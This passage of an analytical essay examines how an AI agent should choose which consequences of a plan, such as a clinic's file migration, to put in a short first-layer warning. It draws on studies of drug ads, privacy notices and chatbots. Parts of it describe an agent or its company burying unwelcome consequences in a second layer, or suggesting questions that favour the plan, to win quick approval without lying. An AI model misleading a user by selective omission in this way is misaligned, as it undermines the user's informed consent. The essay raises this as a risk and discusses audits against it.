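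A warning can also work without changing the reader's decision. The manager might read that the billing firm will temporarily lose access, understand what that means and sensibly go ahead. A researcher who measured only whether people changed their minds would conclude that the warning had not reached her.

### Paid readers and ordinary users

Most of these studies probably overstate how much people read in everyday life. The Behavioural Insights Team told its participants that questions were coming and paid them about 10 pence for each correct answer, which gave them a reason to read that online shoppers don't have. Even so, only 16% of people who saw the standard link to the shop's privacy policy opened it. According to the Behavioural Insights Team's review, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen studied the browsing of American households and found that only one or two in every thousand people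 shopping for software opened the licence agreement. The difference between software licences and privacy policies is unlikely to explain a gap of about a hundredfold.

Being watched makes people more attentive as well. When Pearman and colleagues asked people to think aloud on a video call, five out of six noticed that HIPAA would not cover the data on the second design. In the survey, where nobody was watching, only about one person in five knew this after the first pass, with no significant difference between the designs. Researchers also tend to discard the participants who behave most like ordinary users. Méndez and Such recruited 600 people because they expected to exclude 15–30% for inattention, and they analysed 454 people's answers.

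Real users may read more when they have something at stake, as the manager does. The agent's list is also about a job she has just requested, so she has less reason to dismiss it as legal boilerplate. But she wants to get the job done. The people trying to reach the insurer's chatbot also wanted to get something done, and most of them missed a three-sentence warning.

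## What should go on the short list, and when does it beat a full one?

People miss much of even a three-sentence warning, so an agent limited to three lines shouldn't use one on something minor or obvious. Its designers could tell it to rank consequences by severity and probability, to put irreversible ones first, or to name those the reader wouldn't expect. These rules can produce different short lists from the same 40 consequences.

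### Three ways to rank the same consequences

Ranking warnings by expected harm (severity times probability) suits an agent that serves thousands of clinics, because over many migrations it puts the largest total losses first. But it can rank a disaster for a few clinics below a nuisance for all of them, and it requires probabilities that the agent may have to guess.

Ranking by irreversibility doesn't require estimating probabilities. If the billing firm loses access, the manager can restore it once someone complains, so a missed warning causes only a delay. If the access log disappears for good, only a warning beforehand can help her. However, many permanent changes are trivial. For example, the migration might overwrite the "last opened" dates on thousands of old files.

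One reason to list what the reader least expects is that a warning adds little if the reader already knows what it says. A manager who has planned for the billing firm to lose access gains nothing from being told about it. But many surprises are harmless, so the rule also has to consider how much is at stake.

The three rules fit together if the agent asks how much harm a warning would prevent. That is the chance that the consequence matters, multiplied by the loss that the manager could avoid if warned in time, multiplied by the chance that she doesn't already expect it. Here are invented figures for four of the clinic's consequences:

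| Consequence | Chance that it matters | Cost if it does | Expected cost | Avoidable with a warning | Chance she expects it | Value of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient links stop working | 100% | $1,500 | $1,500 | $1,200 | 50% | $600 |
| Earlier versions are lost | 10% | $5,000 | $500 | $5,000 | 20% | $400 |
| Billing firm loses access | 100% | $400 | $400 | $400 | 75% | $100 |
| Access log disappears | 2% | $15,000 | $300 | $15,000 | 10% | $270 |

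Ranking the items by expected harm alone gives the agent's original three. Ranking them by how much a warning would help puts the log ahead of the billing firm, because the manager could save the log by exporting it first and probably won't think to.

The US Food and Drug Administration has considered a similar rule for television drug advertisements. *Content of Risk Information in the Major Statement* (2017), a request for public comment, suggests naming only risks that are severe, serious or actionable. A serious risk may put the patient in hospital or cause lasting disability or a birth defect, and a severe risk also threatens life. An actionable risk is one the patient would know about or recognise and could act on, such as a swelling face that calls for immediate medical help. None of the definitions includes likelihood, so a rare life-threatening reaction qualifies but a common headache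 usually doesn't.

### Warning only of unwelcome surprises

Ayres and Schwartz (2014), in *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law*, make the fullest case for warning people about unexpected terms. They observe that people learn a good deal about contracts from friends, experience and consumer reports, without reading them. Car buyers, for example, know that the warranty will run out but may not know that a contract requires them to sue in a distant court. Ayres and Schwartz use "term optimism" to describe people expecting a contract to be more favourable than it is, and they would limit warnings to terms that are worse than people expect.

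Under their proposal, large sellers would have to survey customers about what they think the contract contains. A seller could enforce any term that was at least as good as the median customer expected, even if it appeared only in the small print. It could enforce a worse term only by putting it in a warning box with a standard government border and getting the customer's separate agreement. The box would list terms in order of how likely customers' mistakes about them were to affect the purchase.

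A 1989 survey of 1,484 American adults about home insurance shows how this differs from ranking by severity. Most people did not know that a standard policy excludes floods, earthquakes and mudslides, so those exclusions would be candidates for the box. Most did know that it excludes nuclear accidents, so this rule would leave them out, although a list of the worst possible losses might well begin with them. The rule would also leave out riots, which 54% wrongly thought their policy did not cover. Those people had bought insurance while expecting less than they got, so correcting them would not have changed their decision.

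Ayres and Schwartz treat optimism and pessimism differently because sellers have a reason to correct only pessimism. A customer who wrongly fears a bad term may not buy, while one who wrongly expects a good term buys anyway. In their economic model, optimistic customers also let sellers offer everyone worse terms, because fewer customers leave when the contract gets worse.

Later privacy research suggests that unwelcome surprises are common. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Rao, Schaub and colleagues (2016) compared people's expectations of how websites handle their data with the sites' policies. For example, 90% of participants did not expect banks to collect health information, although banks do. *Misalignments and Demographic Differences in Expected and Actual Privacy Settings on Facebook* reports that all 195 users in its sample were wrong about at least one of their own settings, and often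 thought their settings were more restrictive than they were.

One objection to the warning box is that people who don't read contracts won't read boxes either. Ayres and Schwartz reply that people read when the expected benefit exceeds the effort, and that a short box in the same format everywhere would reduce the effort. The evidence so far is discouraging. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's warning box taught people little and did not noticeably change what they disclosed. But those people saw an unfamiliar box once, so the experiment could not test whether more people would read a standard box as they got used to it.

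The rule also depends on what the typical customer expects and cares about. Ayres and Schwartz would make an exception for rare mistakes that are very costly. Otherwise, they accept that highlighting terms that matter only to unusual customers could distract everyone else. The access log is hard to classify under this rule because most managers would probably be wrong about it, but the mistake would harm very few of them.

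### Leaving out what people already know

If the short list should cover what would surprise people, it can probably leave out what they already know. A privacy researcher makes this case in The Conversation, using fitness trackers as an example. Most people know that a tracker counts their steps, so a notice doesn't need to mention it, but they don't expect the company to combine their data and share it with others.

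In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Gluck, Schaub and colleagues (2016) shortened privacy notices for fitness trackers by removing practices that a large majority of people already knew about. In some cases people became less aware of the removed practices, and they became no more aware of those that remained. In *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2026) likewise warn that removing well-known facts can reduce awareness overall.

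The loss may have occurred because some people didn't already know the familiar facts and the notice was their chance to learn them, or because others took silence to mean that the company did not do the thing. The missing gain is a bigger problem for layering, because designers drop items to make people notice the rest. Cutting a list from 40 items to three is a much bigger change than removing a few familiar lines, so it may still help, but a designer can't assume that every removal will draw attention to another item.

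### Drug advertisements with fewer risks

An experiment by FDA officials and the research institute RTI International provides better support for a short list. American television advertisements for prescription drugs must state the major risks, and critics disagree about whether the usual list is too long or leaves out too much. In *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure*, Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues (2018) recruited 500 people with depression, 500 with insomnia and 500 with high cholesterol. Each person watched an advertisement for a drug for their condition, with either the original risk statement or one limited to the serious and actionable risks. Some versions added a sentence saying there were other risks.

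Mezher (2017), in *FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info*, gives the length of the lists and the results for each group:

| Group and drug | Risks, original | Risks, shortened | Recall of serious and actionable risks | Recognition of those risks | Recognition of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, Abilify | 17 | 8 | Better | Better | Better |
| Insomnia, Lunesta | 11 | 6 | Better | Better | Better |
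| High cholesterol, Crestor | 6 | 4 | Better | No significant change | No significant change |

The group whose list was cut least gained least, as one would expect if each item takes attention from the others. But the groups also differed in their illness and their drug, so the pattern may have another cause. The better scores are for risks that were on both lists, so they show what the short list gains. A full account would subtract what people no longer learned about the risks the researchers left out. Mezher also notes that earlier research on the length of risk statements had produced mixed results.

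Shortening the list affected people's opinions less consistently. It changed how severe the risks seemed only in the depression group, and how large the benefit seemed only in the cholesterol group. The effect on perceived risk was clearer in other experiments. RAPS, a society for people who work in drug and device regulation, describes five studies in which about 3,000 people saw advertisements that listed either every side effect or only the major ones. Niro Sivanathan, one of the researchers, says in Fierce Pharma's *Opposite (side) effect?* that listing every side effect makes people rate a drug as less risky and easier to sell.

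Sivanathan attributes warning dilution to people averaging risks when they should add them up. Suppose someone rates two serious side effects at nine and eight out of ten, for an average of 8.5. If the advertisement also mentions dry mouth and drowsiness, which they rate at two each, the average falls to 5.25 even though the total rises from 17 to 21. This can happen even when people notice and remember every item, so an agent that adds 37 small consequences to three large ones could make its plan look safer. Emphasizing the serious risks reduced the effect, so a designer can counter it without hiding anything.

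The short list seems worth supplementing with a sentence saying that there are other risks, so that people don't assume it is complete. In Betts and colleagues' experiment, such a sentence did not interfere with viewers' grasp of the other information, and recognition scores for it ranged from 63% to 70% after a correction for guessing. But a substantial minority probably missed it, and people who recognise a sentence may not act on it. Pink Sheet's *TV Drug Ads* (2017) reports that people who saw fewer risks said they did not have enough information. That is a drawback in an advertisement, but it could be useful when an agent gives the list, because a manager who feels underinformed has a reason to ask for more.

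Short lists also have a bigger advantage on television than in text on a screen. Viewers can't slow down an announcer reading out 17 risks, whereas the manager can spend longer on a written list. In a later FDA study of print advertisements, reported in Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Rx Drug Promo Study Answers $798,000 Question*, people looked longer at advertisements with longer safety information, but it was unclear whether they understood more.

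### The break-even point

A short list makes its items easier to notice and the omitted ones harder to find. A simple calculation can illustrate how the gain compares with the loss, but it uses assumed values and is not a published result.

Let *a(n)* be the chance that the manager notices any given item in a list of *n*. The agent shows *k* items and holds back the others. Let *q* be the chance that she opens or asks about an omitted item, and *r* the chance that the answer then reaches her. Each item has a weight for its importance. The items on the short list have a share *W_top* of the total weight, and the omitted items have the rest, *W_rest*.

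With the full list, she notices a share *a(n)* of everything important. With layering, she gets *a(k)* × *W_top* from the short list and *qr* × *W_rest* from the second layer. Layering therefore does better when

(*a(k)* − *a(n)*) × *W_top* > (*a(n)* − *qr*) × *W_rest*.

The left side is the gain on the items shown and the right side is the loss on those held back. Because the two shares add up to one, the condition can also be written as

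*W_top* > (*a(n)* − *qr*) / (*a(k)* − *qr*).

Suppose the manager has a 70% chance of noticing an item in a list of three and a 20% chance in a list of 40, that she asks about an omitted item 10% of the time, and that 90% of the answers get through. To match the full list, the short list then has to hold 0.11/0.61, or about 18%, of the total importance. Three items picked at random from 40 would hold about 7.5% on average, so the agent has to choose with some skill, but not great skill. The items it shows need to be only about 2.7 times as important, on average, as the items it holds back.

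The result depends heavily on how often she asks:

| Chance that she asks (*q*) | Chance that an omitted item reaches her | Importance the short list must hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 29% |
| 2.5% | 2% | 26% |
| 10% | 9% | 18% |
| 20% | 18% | 4% |
| 25% | 23% | Any amount |

Above about 22%, layering beats the full list for every item, including those the short list leaves out. Below that, layering makes her more likely to learn about some items but less likely to learn about others. At 10%, for example, her chance of learning about the access log falls from 20% with the full list to 9% with layering.

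A short list that works well on average can still serve a particular clinic badly. If each warning has the value given in the earlier table and the remaining 36 consequences are worth $10 each, the agent's original three warnings account for 64% of the total value for clinics in general, far above the break-even point. For a clinic already in a dispute, the log is certain to matter and its warning is worth $13,500. The same three warnings then account for only 7% of the total, and the manager would be better off with all 40.

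A link to the whole second layer is also much less useful than the calculation so far suggests, because the 90% figure applies to a direct answer to a question about the log. A manager who clicks "show the other 37" faces a long list again and has only about a 20% chance of noticing the log in it. If 10% of managers click, the chance that a manager notices the log is 2%, and the break-even share rises to 26%. Even if every manager clicked, each would be no more likely to notice the log than if the agent had shown the full list at the start. Only questions can make an omitted item more likely to reach a manager than the full list would, so it matters a great deal how often people ask them.

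The assumed benefit of brevity may also be too high. Only about two in five people took in the main point of the insurer's three-sentence box. With a 40% chance of noticing an item on the short list, the break-even share rises from 18% to 35%. If shortening the list doesn't help people notice what remains, as Gluck and colleagues found, layering can't beat the full list at these rates of asking. But 20% may be too high an estimate of the chance of noticing an item on a list of 40. If the true figure is below 9%, layering does better even for the omitted items.

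The calculation also favors layering because it assumes that people are equally likely to notice every item in the long list. A designer could put the serious items at the top. Ayres and Schwartz cite research on college rankings, in which an alphabetical list with each college's rank beside its name did not affect applications, but a list with the best colleges first did. If the manager had a 50% chance of noticing each of the top three items in a ranked list of 40, and an 18% chance of noticing each of the others, the short list would have to hold 31% of the importance to do better.

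Some of the remaining assumptions favour the full list. The calculation ignores the time the manager saves with a short list and the way minor items can make serious ones look milder. It also assumes she is no more likely to ask about important items than trivial ones, which is too pessimistic when she knows a subject affects her. One assumption, that a short list doesn't reassure her, favours layering. If three mild consequences convince her that the plan is safe, she may stop thinking about problems that would have occurred to her without any warning.

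### Can an AI choose the right items?

If a short list needs to cover only 18% to 35% of the total importance, choosing it may not be very hard. Decision analysts modelled patients deciding whether to have surgery to clear a blocked artery in the neck, and estimated that 93% could make an informed decision if they knew about five or so of the many risks. That is encouraging, but the analysts studied one well-researched operation, whereas an agent has to rank the consequences of a new plan for someone it may barely know.

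Language models have had trouble keeping qualifications when they shorten a text. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. A typical error was to turn a finding about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o, did this in 26% to 73% of cases even when asked for accuracy. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

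Those models are well out of date, so the rates may not hold for current ones. The task was also different, because a summary can overstate a finding and still mention the right subjects. But the error would matter in a first layer. Dropping "some" from "Earlier versions of some documents will be lost" makes the line shorter and more alarming, and "staff may need to sign in again" sounds harmless if it leaves out that they will be locked out during surgery hours. Freiberger and colleagues found a related fault in their own tool for explaining privacy policies, where some of the answers used euphemisms. An agent could therefore select the right consequence and still describe it too mildly to be useful.

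A model's main advantage over a printed label is that it can make a different list for each person. In the clinic example, replacing the billing firm with the access log raises the short list's share of importance from 7% to 97% for the manager in a dispute. The agent would have to know about the dispute to make that change, perhaps from a lawyer's letter among the files it was moving. Reading her correspondence to find out what to warn her about might itself be an unwelcome surprise.

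It is not yet clear how much tailoring helps in practice. Freiberger and colleagues call concise information tailored to the user's interests the most promising approach, but they also cite an earlier attempt to match privacy information to people's preferences, which concluded that "a long road lies ahead". People's stated preferences are also a poor guide if they don't know what could affect them. The manager could truthfully say that she cares most about patients and billing, and an agent that relied on her answer would leave out the log.

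### The power to choose

With the values used above, moving a consequence from the first layer to the second cuts the manager's chance of learning about it from 70% to 9%. A company that wants quick approvals can therefore largely hide a consequence without making a false statement. Ayres and Schwartz's account of sellers also applies, because the company would gain by correcting a manager's exaggerated fears but lose by correcting her false hopes.

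Industry support doesn't prove that a shorter list is a trick. According to RAPS, the drug makers' lobbying group PhRMA backed the FDA's proposal, arguing that long statements reduce understanding and can frighten patients out of taking their medicine. If Sivanathan is right that long lists help to sell drugs, the change could reduce the companies' sales. Under the proposal, published definitions would limit which risks a company could omit, and anyone could check the official labelling to see what it had left out. But an agent that ranks the consequences of its own plan has neither constraint unless somebody imposes it.

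Keeping the full list as a record would supply the second one. According to The Conversation, regulators use privacy policies to investigate companies, even though consumers rarely read them, and short notices can exist alongside the full text. An auditor with records from 1,000 migrations could look for consequences that later caused complaints and count how often the agent had left them out of the first layer. The audit would miss any consequence that the agent never put on the list of 40.

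Ayres and Schwartz would also require sellers to show, through independent testing, that most people who read the box understand how the term affects them. The same test would suit an agent's first layer, and it would catch vague wording as well as poorly chosen items. But it would be harder to run, because an agent writes a new list for every job, while a seller can test one contract that millions will sign.

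## Do people ask questions when they can?

With the figures above, a short list backed by answers does better on every item than a list of 40 if the manager asks about each omitted item more than about 22% of the time. The best evidence on whether people ask that often comes from medical studies that showed patients core information, offered them more and recorded what they chose.

### A genetics chatbot

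BRIDGE, a trial at two large American health systems, compared a chatbot with ordinary genetic counselling for people whose family history suggested an inherited risk of cancer. *Bridging Technology and Pretest Genetic Services* (Yi, Kaiser-Jackson and colleagues, 2025) analysed the chatbot's transcripts. The researchers invited 1,554 patients to use the chatbot. Excluding 13 people whose transcripts the researchers could not download, 468 started a chat and 391 finished.

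The chat worked much like a layered disclosure. Everyone who finished saw the same core information, based on what a counsellor covers before a genetic test. At nine points in the script, patients could click to read more about a topic or move on. They could also type a question at any time, and the software suggested similar questions that had prewritten answers. If there were none, it sent the question to the research team. At the end, the chatbot asked whether the patient wanted to go ahead with testing.

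Of those who finished, 85.9% selected at least one extra topic, which sounds like a strong appetite for detail. But their interest was uneven:

| Extra topic | Finishers who selected it |
|---|---|
| Basics of genetics and cancer | 77.2% |
| Ways to lower cancer risk | 30.7% |
| Which genes the test covers | 28.4% |
| What in their medical record made them eligible | 28.1% |
| Types of test result | 6.6% |
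| What a positive result means | 2.6% |
| Gene mutations | 1.5% |
| Risk percentages | 1.0% |
| Why the risk is uncertain | 0% |

Most people took the introduction, which came first, but they took only about 12% of the possible extras across the other eight topics. Three of those topics still drew between 28% and 31% of people, above the 22% mark. Offering more on request could work better than a long list for topics like these, but it would work much worse for the size of the risk and its uncertainty, which matter a good deal to someone deciding about a test.

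Nobody opened the explanation of uncertainty, but few people may have been offered it. *Patient Interactions With an Automated Conversational Agent Delivering Pretest Genetics Education* (Chavez-Yenter, Kimball and colleagues, 2021), which describes a small pilot of BRIDGE, lists the explanation in its results as a sub-item of the risk figures. If the full trial's chatbot also offered it only to people who had opened the percentages, just four people could have declined it. The core text may also have told the others as much about risk as they wanted.

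Only 41 people, or 10.5% of those who finished, typed a question. They asked 62 questions, including 17 about the cost of the test, 15 about practical matters such as how long results take, 14 about genetics or the test itself, and six about their own health.

Two of the questions were about whether a result could affect the person's future insurance, so at most two of the 391 patients (about 0.5%) asked about this. It is the closest parallel to the clinic's access log, because it is a side effect of the plan that many people wouldn't foresee. It can also matter, since the federal law against genetic discrimination covers health insurance but not life insurance. The 10.5% figure counts patients who asked about anything, so it overstates how often people ask about one particular consequence, as the manager has to.

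Yi and colleagues suggest that people may have asked little because the script had already told them what they needed, but they did not ask patients whether it had. In the pilot, a genetic counselling assistant also contacted patients after the chat, so some may have saved their questions for a person. But the 391 people who finished the chat were probably more interested than the 1,073 who never started, and even they rarely typed anything.

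### Did the answers change decisions?

Patients who wanted more information were less ready to have the test. Of those who finished, 80.6% said yes to testing, 17.4% were unsure and 2% said no. The odds of a yes were 54% lower for people who typed a question than for those who didn't, and 67% lower for people who selected three or more topics than for those who selected none. For someone who would otherwise have an 80% chance of saying yes, those odds correspond to chances of about 65% and 57%, respectively.

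The answers may have changed patients' minds, since learning about the test's cost or limits gives them a reason to hesitate. If so, information on request does what a disclosure should do. Or patients who already had doubts may have asked more questions. A scripted answer that missed the point could also have left someone unsure. The study can't separate these explanations because patients chose whether to ask. To tell which is right, researchers would have to hide the question box from a randomly chosen half of the patients.

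The pilot has the same limitation. Among the 30 people who finished it, the nine who were unsure about testing selected an average of 3.7 extra topics and typed an average of 1.1 questions, while the 21 who said yes averaged 1.9 extra topics and 0.1 questions.

The link in the full trial is also statistically fragile, because it was significant only when Yi and colleagues left race and ethnicity out of their model. Including those variables meant dropping 34 people with missing records, and neither result was then significant. The estimate for typed questions changed little, though, from 54% lower odds to 50%, so the smaller sample probably explains most of the loss of significance.

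If people with doubts ask more questions, that is a problem for the clinic's agent. A manager who feels sure about the migration most needs the warning about the log, but she is less likely than an uneasy manager to ask questions before approving the migration.

### Chatbots that can answer more

BRIDGE's chatbot could give only prewritten answers, and people may stop typing to a chatbot that often fails to understand them. This seems to have happened with Rosa, a Norwegian chatbot for people at risk of hereditary breast and ovarian cancer. *Evaluation of the Rosa Chatbot Providing Genetic Information to Patients at Risk* (Siglen, Vetti and colleagues, 2023) reports that 724 of the 884 commands Rosa received (81.9%) were clicks on ready-made options such as "read more". Users typed the other 160, and Rosa had no answer for 85 of them. Several people said in interviews that, because of this,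 they clicked options instead of writing their own questions.

The high share of clicks therefore reflects Rosa's failures as well as its users' preferences. Excluding visits in which someone only opened the app, users typed an average of one question per visit, compared with about one for every six finishers in BRIDGE. Some of the questions typed to Rosa may have been second attempts at one it had not understood. Privacy rules kept the researchers from recording each person's use, so a few keen users could have typed most of the questions.

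Language models can interpret far more of what people type. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) describes ten chatbots, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that were offered to German rheumatology patients between September 2025 and January 2026. The chatbots replied that they could not answer in only 4.2% of 6,291 exchanges, and the median session had three questions. But people reached the chatbots through leaflets, posters and newsletters, and many presumably did so because they already had a question. The study does not report how many people saw these materials but did not use the chatbots.

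*Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* (Donner, Knauer and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the manager's situation, because the patients heard an explanation first and could then ask about it. A doctor in Berlin explained hip replacement and its risks to 36 people about to have the operation. The first 12 asked the doctor an average of 1.67 questions. The next 12 asked an average of 3.25 questions, which the doctor typed into ChatGPT before reading out its answers. The last 12 used a version of ChatGPT that drew on the hospital's own documents, and they asked an average of 4.33 questions.

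Only the difference between the last group and the first was statistically significant. The researchers also didn't assign patients at random, and some patients may have asked extra questions out of curiosity about ChatGPT's answers. A doctor waiting at a keyboard for the next question also encourages questions more than a text box does. Even so, only eight of the 91 questions patients asked ChatGPT were about complications, perhaps because the doctor had just covered them.

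*Application of artificial intelligence as postoperative support for patients undergoing thoracic surgery* gives similar but weaker evidence. It reports that 35 of the 49 patients who agreed to take part had questions for ChatGPT, but it dates the chats to March and April 2025 and names the model as GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until that August.

In everyday use, people often take an AI's advice without asking anything further. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 cases in which someone consulted an AI about a purchase. In 49 of them (73.1%), the person sent no further message about it. In the other 18, people sent a total of 47 messages. Some of these asked about prices or cancellation terms, and such questions might uncover an unwelcome consequence.

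Other data show more follow-up, but much of it seems to come from users correcting the AI ("no, I meant the other file") rather than asking about consequences. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), 61.5% of conversations included at least one further prompt, and the share was 69.2% for planning and advice. Users reported that the AI had failed in 30% of these conversations, compared with 12% of those that ended after one exchange.

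People may also question an AI less when its output looks finished, as when a manager gets a tidy migration plan with an "Approve" button. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) studied 9,830 multi-turn conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. When Claude produced something such as a document or an app, users were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, though Anthropic acknowledges that they may have been checking the product elsewhere. Of the users who kept refining the work, 22.8% pointed out missing context, compared with 5.7% of the rest.

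An agent's own helpful questions could have the same effect. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a car. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. These people were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they sent fewer follow-up requests and accepted more of the flawed recommendations the researchers had planted. They were especially likely to miss a flaw in the part of the decision the assistant had asked about. If the agent asks the manager which patient records to move first, she may assume that it has considered everything else about those records.

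Explanations and sources can also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions, according to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), as cited by Zheng and colleagues. This is sensible when the explanation has answered the question, but an agent that explains its three chosen consequences very well could leave the manager less curious about the other 37.

None of these studies counted how often people ask about a consequence the AI has left out. Language models clearly get more questions from people who came to ask questions, but there is no good evidence yet that the models prompt the question the manager needs.

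### Why people do not ask

People need some knowledge of a subject to see what they are missing. Miyake and Norman made the point in the title of a 1979 paper, *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known*. They had students learn a computer text editor from either an easy manual or a difficult one. Beginners asked more questions about the easy manual, while students with some training asked more about the difficult one. The beginners presumably understood less of the difficult manual but didn't know enough to ask about what confused them.

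Similarly, the manager can ask about the access log only if she knows that it belongs to the old storage account and not to the files. Making the agent available day and night doesn't give her that knowledge. Unlike a scripted chatbot, a language model can answer very general questions, so she could ask "Which of the other 37 can't be undone?" without having heard of access logs, and the answer would include the log. But she still has to think that a general question is worth asking.

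People also overrate how well they understand things. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out step by step how each one worked. Their ratings fell after they tried, because they had mistaken familiarity for knowledge. The manager has moved files hundreds of times, so she may feel that she understands a migration and has nothing to ask. An agent that only waits for questions does nothing to correct this overconfidence, and a short, clear summary could increase it.

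An always-available AI does the most to make asking questions easier. Patients may hold back a question because the doctor is busy, the clinic is closed or they're afraid of sounding foolish. In the interviews about Rosa, 13 of 16 people praised it for being available around the clock, and 12 said there were no stupid questions with a chatbot because nobody knows what you are asking. The manager can't be as sure that nobody will know what she asked if her employer keeps the agent's records. She also gave the job to an agent to save time, and every question delays the job.

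Finally, some people prefer not to know. Patients, for example, may reasonably not want to live with the knowledge of a disease they can't prevent, but other reasons are less respectable. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), people chose between two payments for themselves without knowing which choice would leave another participant worse off. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't.

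A manager who suspects that the migration could harm the clinic's position in its dispute may likewise avoid asking, because the answer could oblige her to postpone the migration or call a lawyer. Layering makes this easier when the log is available only on request, because she can choose not to request it. If the log were in the first layer, she could hardly claim that she didn't know about it.

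### Suggested questions

Suggested questions help most when people know too little to think of their own, because recognising a useful question is easier. In BRIDGE, about eight times as many people selected a topic as typed a question. All 16 people interviewed about Rosa liked its "read more" suggestions, which let them continue without working out what to ask about an unfamiliar subject.

Doctors have tested the same idea for decades with question prompt lists, which are sheets of questions that patients can read before an appointment and choose from. *Interventions Before Consultations for Helping Patients Address Their Information Needs* (Kinnersley, Edwards and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 33 randomised trials of prompt lists, coaching and similar help before consultations. Overall, patients who got such help asked slightly more questions.

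The lists seem to help more with subjects that patients find hard to raise. In a trial by Butow and colleagues (1994), cancer patients with a prompt list asked about as many questions in total as those without one, but 35% asked about their prognosis, compared with 16% of the others. Clayton, Butow and colleagues (2007) found a larger effect in a trial with 174 people who had advanced cancer. Patients with the list asked more than twice as many questions, both overall and about prognosis. Their consultations also lasted longer, an average of 38 minutes instead of 31.

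How the adviser treats the list also matters. Brown, Butow and colleagues (2001) found that a prompt list made cancer patients more anxious and their appointments longer. But when the doctor went through the list with them, they were less anxious, their appointments were shorter and they remembered more. An agent that says "people in your position often ask these" and pauses for a reply might therefore do better than one that puts a row of buttons under its plan. The comparison is limited because these patients were facing a serious illness and had set aside time to discuss it.

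Suggestions may steer people towards what the designer thought of. Cost was the most common subject of typed questions in BRIDGE, but none of the nine topics on the menu mentioned it. The researchers had some warning, because five of the 11 questions in the pilot were about cost or insurance. Some patients typed questions about cost anyway, but others with the same worry may have taken the menu as a guide to what the chatbot could discuss.

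A company that wants quick approvals could deliberately have the agent suggest questions that favor the plan, such as "How much will we save on storage?" and "How soon can you start?" The manager may then feel that she has questioned the plan when she has only heard its advantages, and a record of her clicks would make her look diligent.

Even if its suggested questions are honest, the agent still has to choose which ones to show. If it suggests "Will we still be able to see who opened each patient file?", the manager learns most of what she needs just by reading the question, so the suggestion works as a warning and takes up space in the first layer. Showing 37 suggestions would give her another long list to skim, but if the agent showed only three, it would again have to guess which ones matter to her. A general suggestion such as "What can't be undone?" avoids some of this guesswork because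 it takes up only one line and can lead to many consequences.

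## What do people learn from asking an AI, and are its answers reliable?

The break-even calculation was based on a 90% chance that a manager who asks about an omitted consequence learns the answer. She learns it only if the agent understands her question and answers it correctly, and she takes in the part that matters to her. Researchers have tested both steps, mainly with privacy policies and medical advice, and people did far better in some tests than in others.

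### A privacy policy that people can question

PRISMe, a browser extension that Freiberger and colleagues built, comes close to the layered disclosure this clinic's agent would give. When someone visits a website, the extension passes the site's privacy policy to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model picks criteria that suit the site and scores the policy on each of them from one to five. The user can then go through four layers:

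1. A green, yellow or red face appears beside the web page and shows the average score.
2. Clicking the face opens a panel with the worst problems, meaning the criteria that scored below three.
3. A dashboard shows a separate face for every criterion, with an explanation of the score.
4. A chat answers questions about one criterion or the whole policy. It offers three suggested questions and writes new ones after each answer. On a new website, one of the three is the last question the person asked on the previous site, which makes it easy to compare the two.

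The coloured face shows how warning dilution can return inside a first layer. The face turns green when the average score is above three, so a policy that scores four on four criteria and one on the fifth averages 3.4 and gets a green face. Four participants in the study were confused when a green face led to a panel of alerts. Sivanathan found that people averaged risks in the same way when they judged drug side effects, but here the software calculates the average. The clinic's agent would have the same fault if it gave its plan an overall safety rating.

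Freiberger and colleagues tested PRISMe with 22 people in Leipzig and Chemnitz, all of whom said they rarely or never read privacy policies. A facilitator demonstrated the tool and let participants practise before giving them three tasks, which took about half an hour in total. Participants explored the policies of a news site and PayPal, chose between four online bookshops with identical prices, and then tried the tool on any websites they liked.

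In that time they asked 368 questions, or about 17 each, whereas most patients in the genetics trial typed none. The number ranged from four to 46. Freiberger and colleagues sorted the participants into four rough types:

| Type | People | How they used PRISMe |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted explorers | 7 | Knew what they wanted, asked their own questions and requested evidence |
| Balanced explorers | 8 | Often began with a suggested question, then asked their own |
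| Novice explorers | 4 | Relied heavily on suggestions and spent longer on the first assessment |
| Minimalistic users | 3 | Stopped after a few questions, often satisfied with the faces and summaries |

The questions people asked are encouraging. They often started from a problem PRISMe had flagged, then asked about things outside its criteria, such as whether the news site chose articles to match their profile or how they could get their data erased. One person asked what was most important to avoid doing on the site. A general question like that could lead the clinic's manager to the access log.

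These numbers come from people whom a facilitator had taught to use the tool and given a reason to use it, so they don't show how many people would click the face at home, where privacy is rarely their reason for visiting a site. The study also had no comparison group and did not test comprehension. Participants rated PRISMe's usability very highly (88.9 out of 100) and said they understood the policies better, but readers of layered notices in McDonald and colleagues' study were also confident, and they got many answers wrong.

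### Reading alone or with an agent

In *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents*, Sun, Zhou and Jiang (2024) ran a controlled experiment on what people learned. They randomly assigned 100 people either to read a privacy policy or to go through it with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The agent sorts the policy's paragraphs into ten categories and reports how many it found in each. For the film website IMDb, it reported 16 paragraphs on the data the company collects, 11 on sharing data with others, and 17 ways to opt out. The user can then ask about any category or type another question.

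| Average result | Reading alone | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
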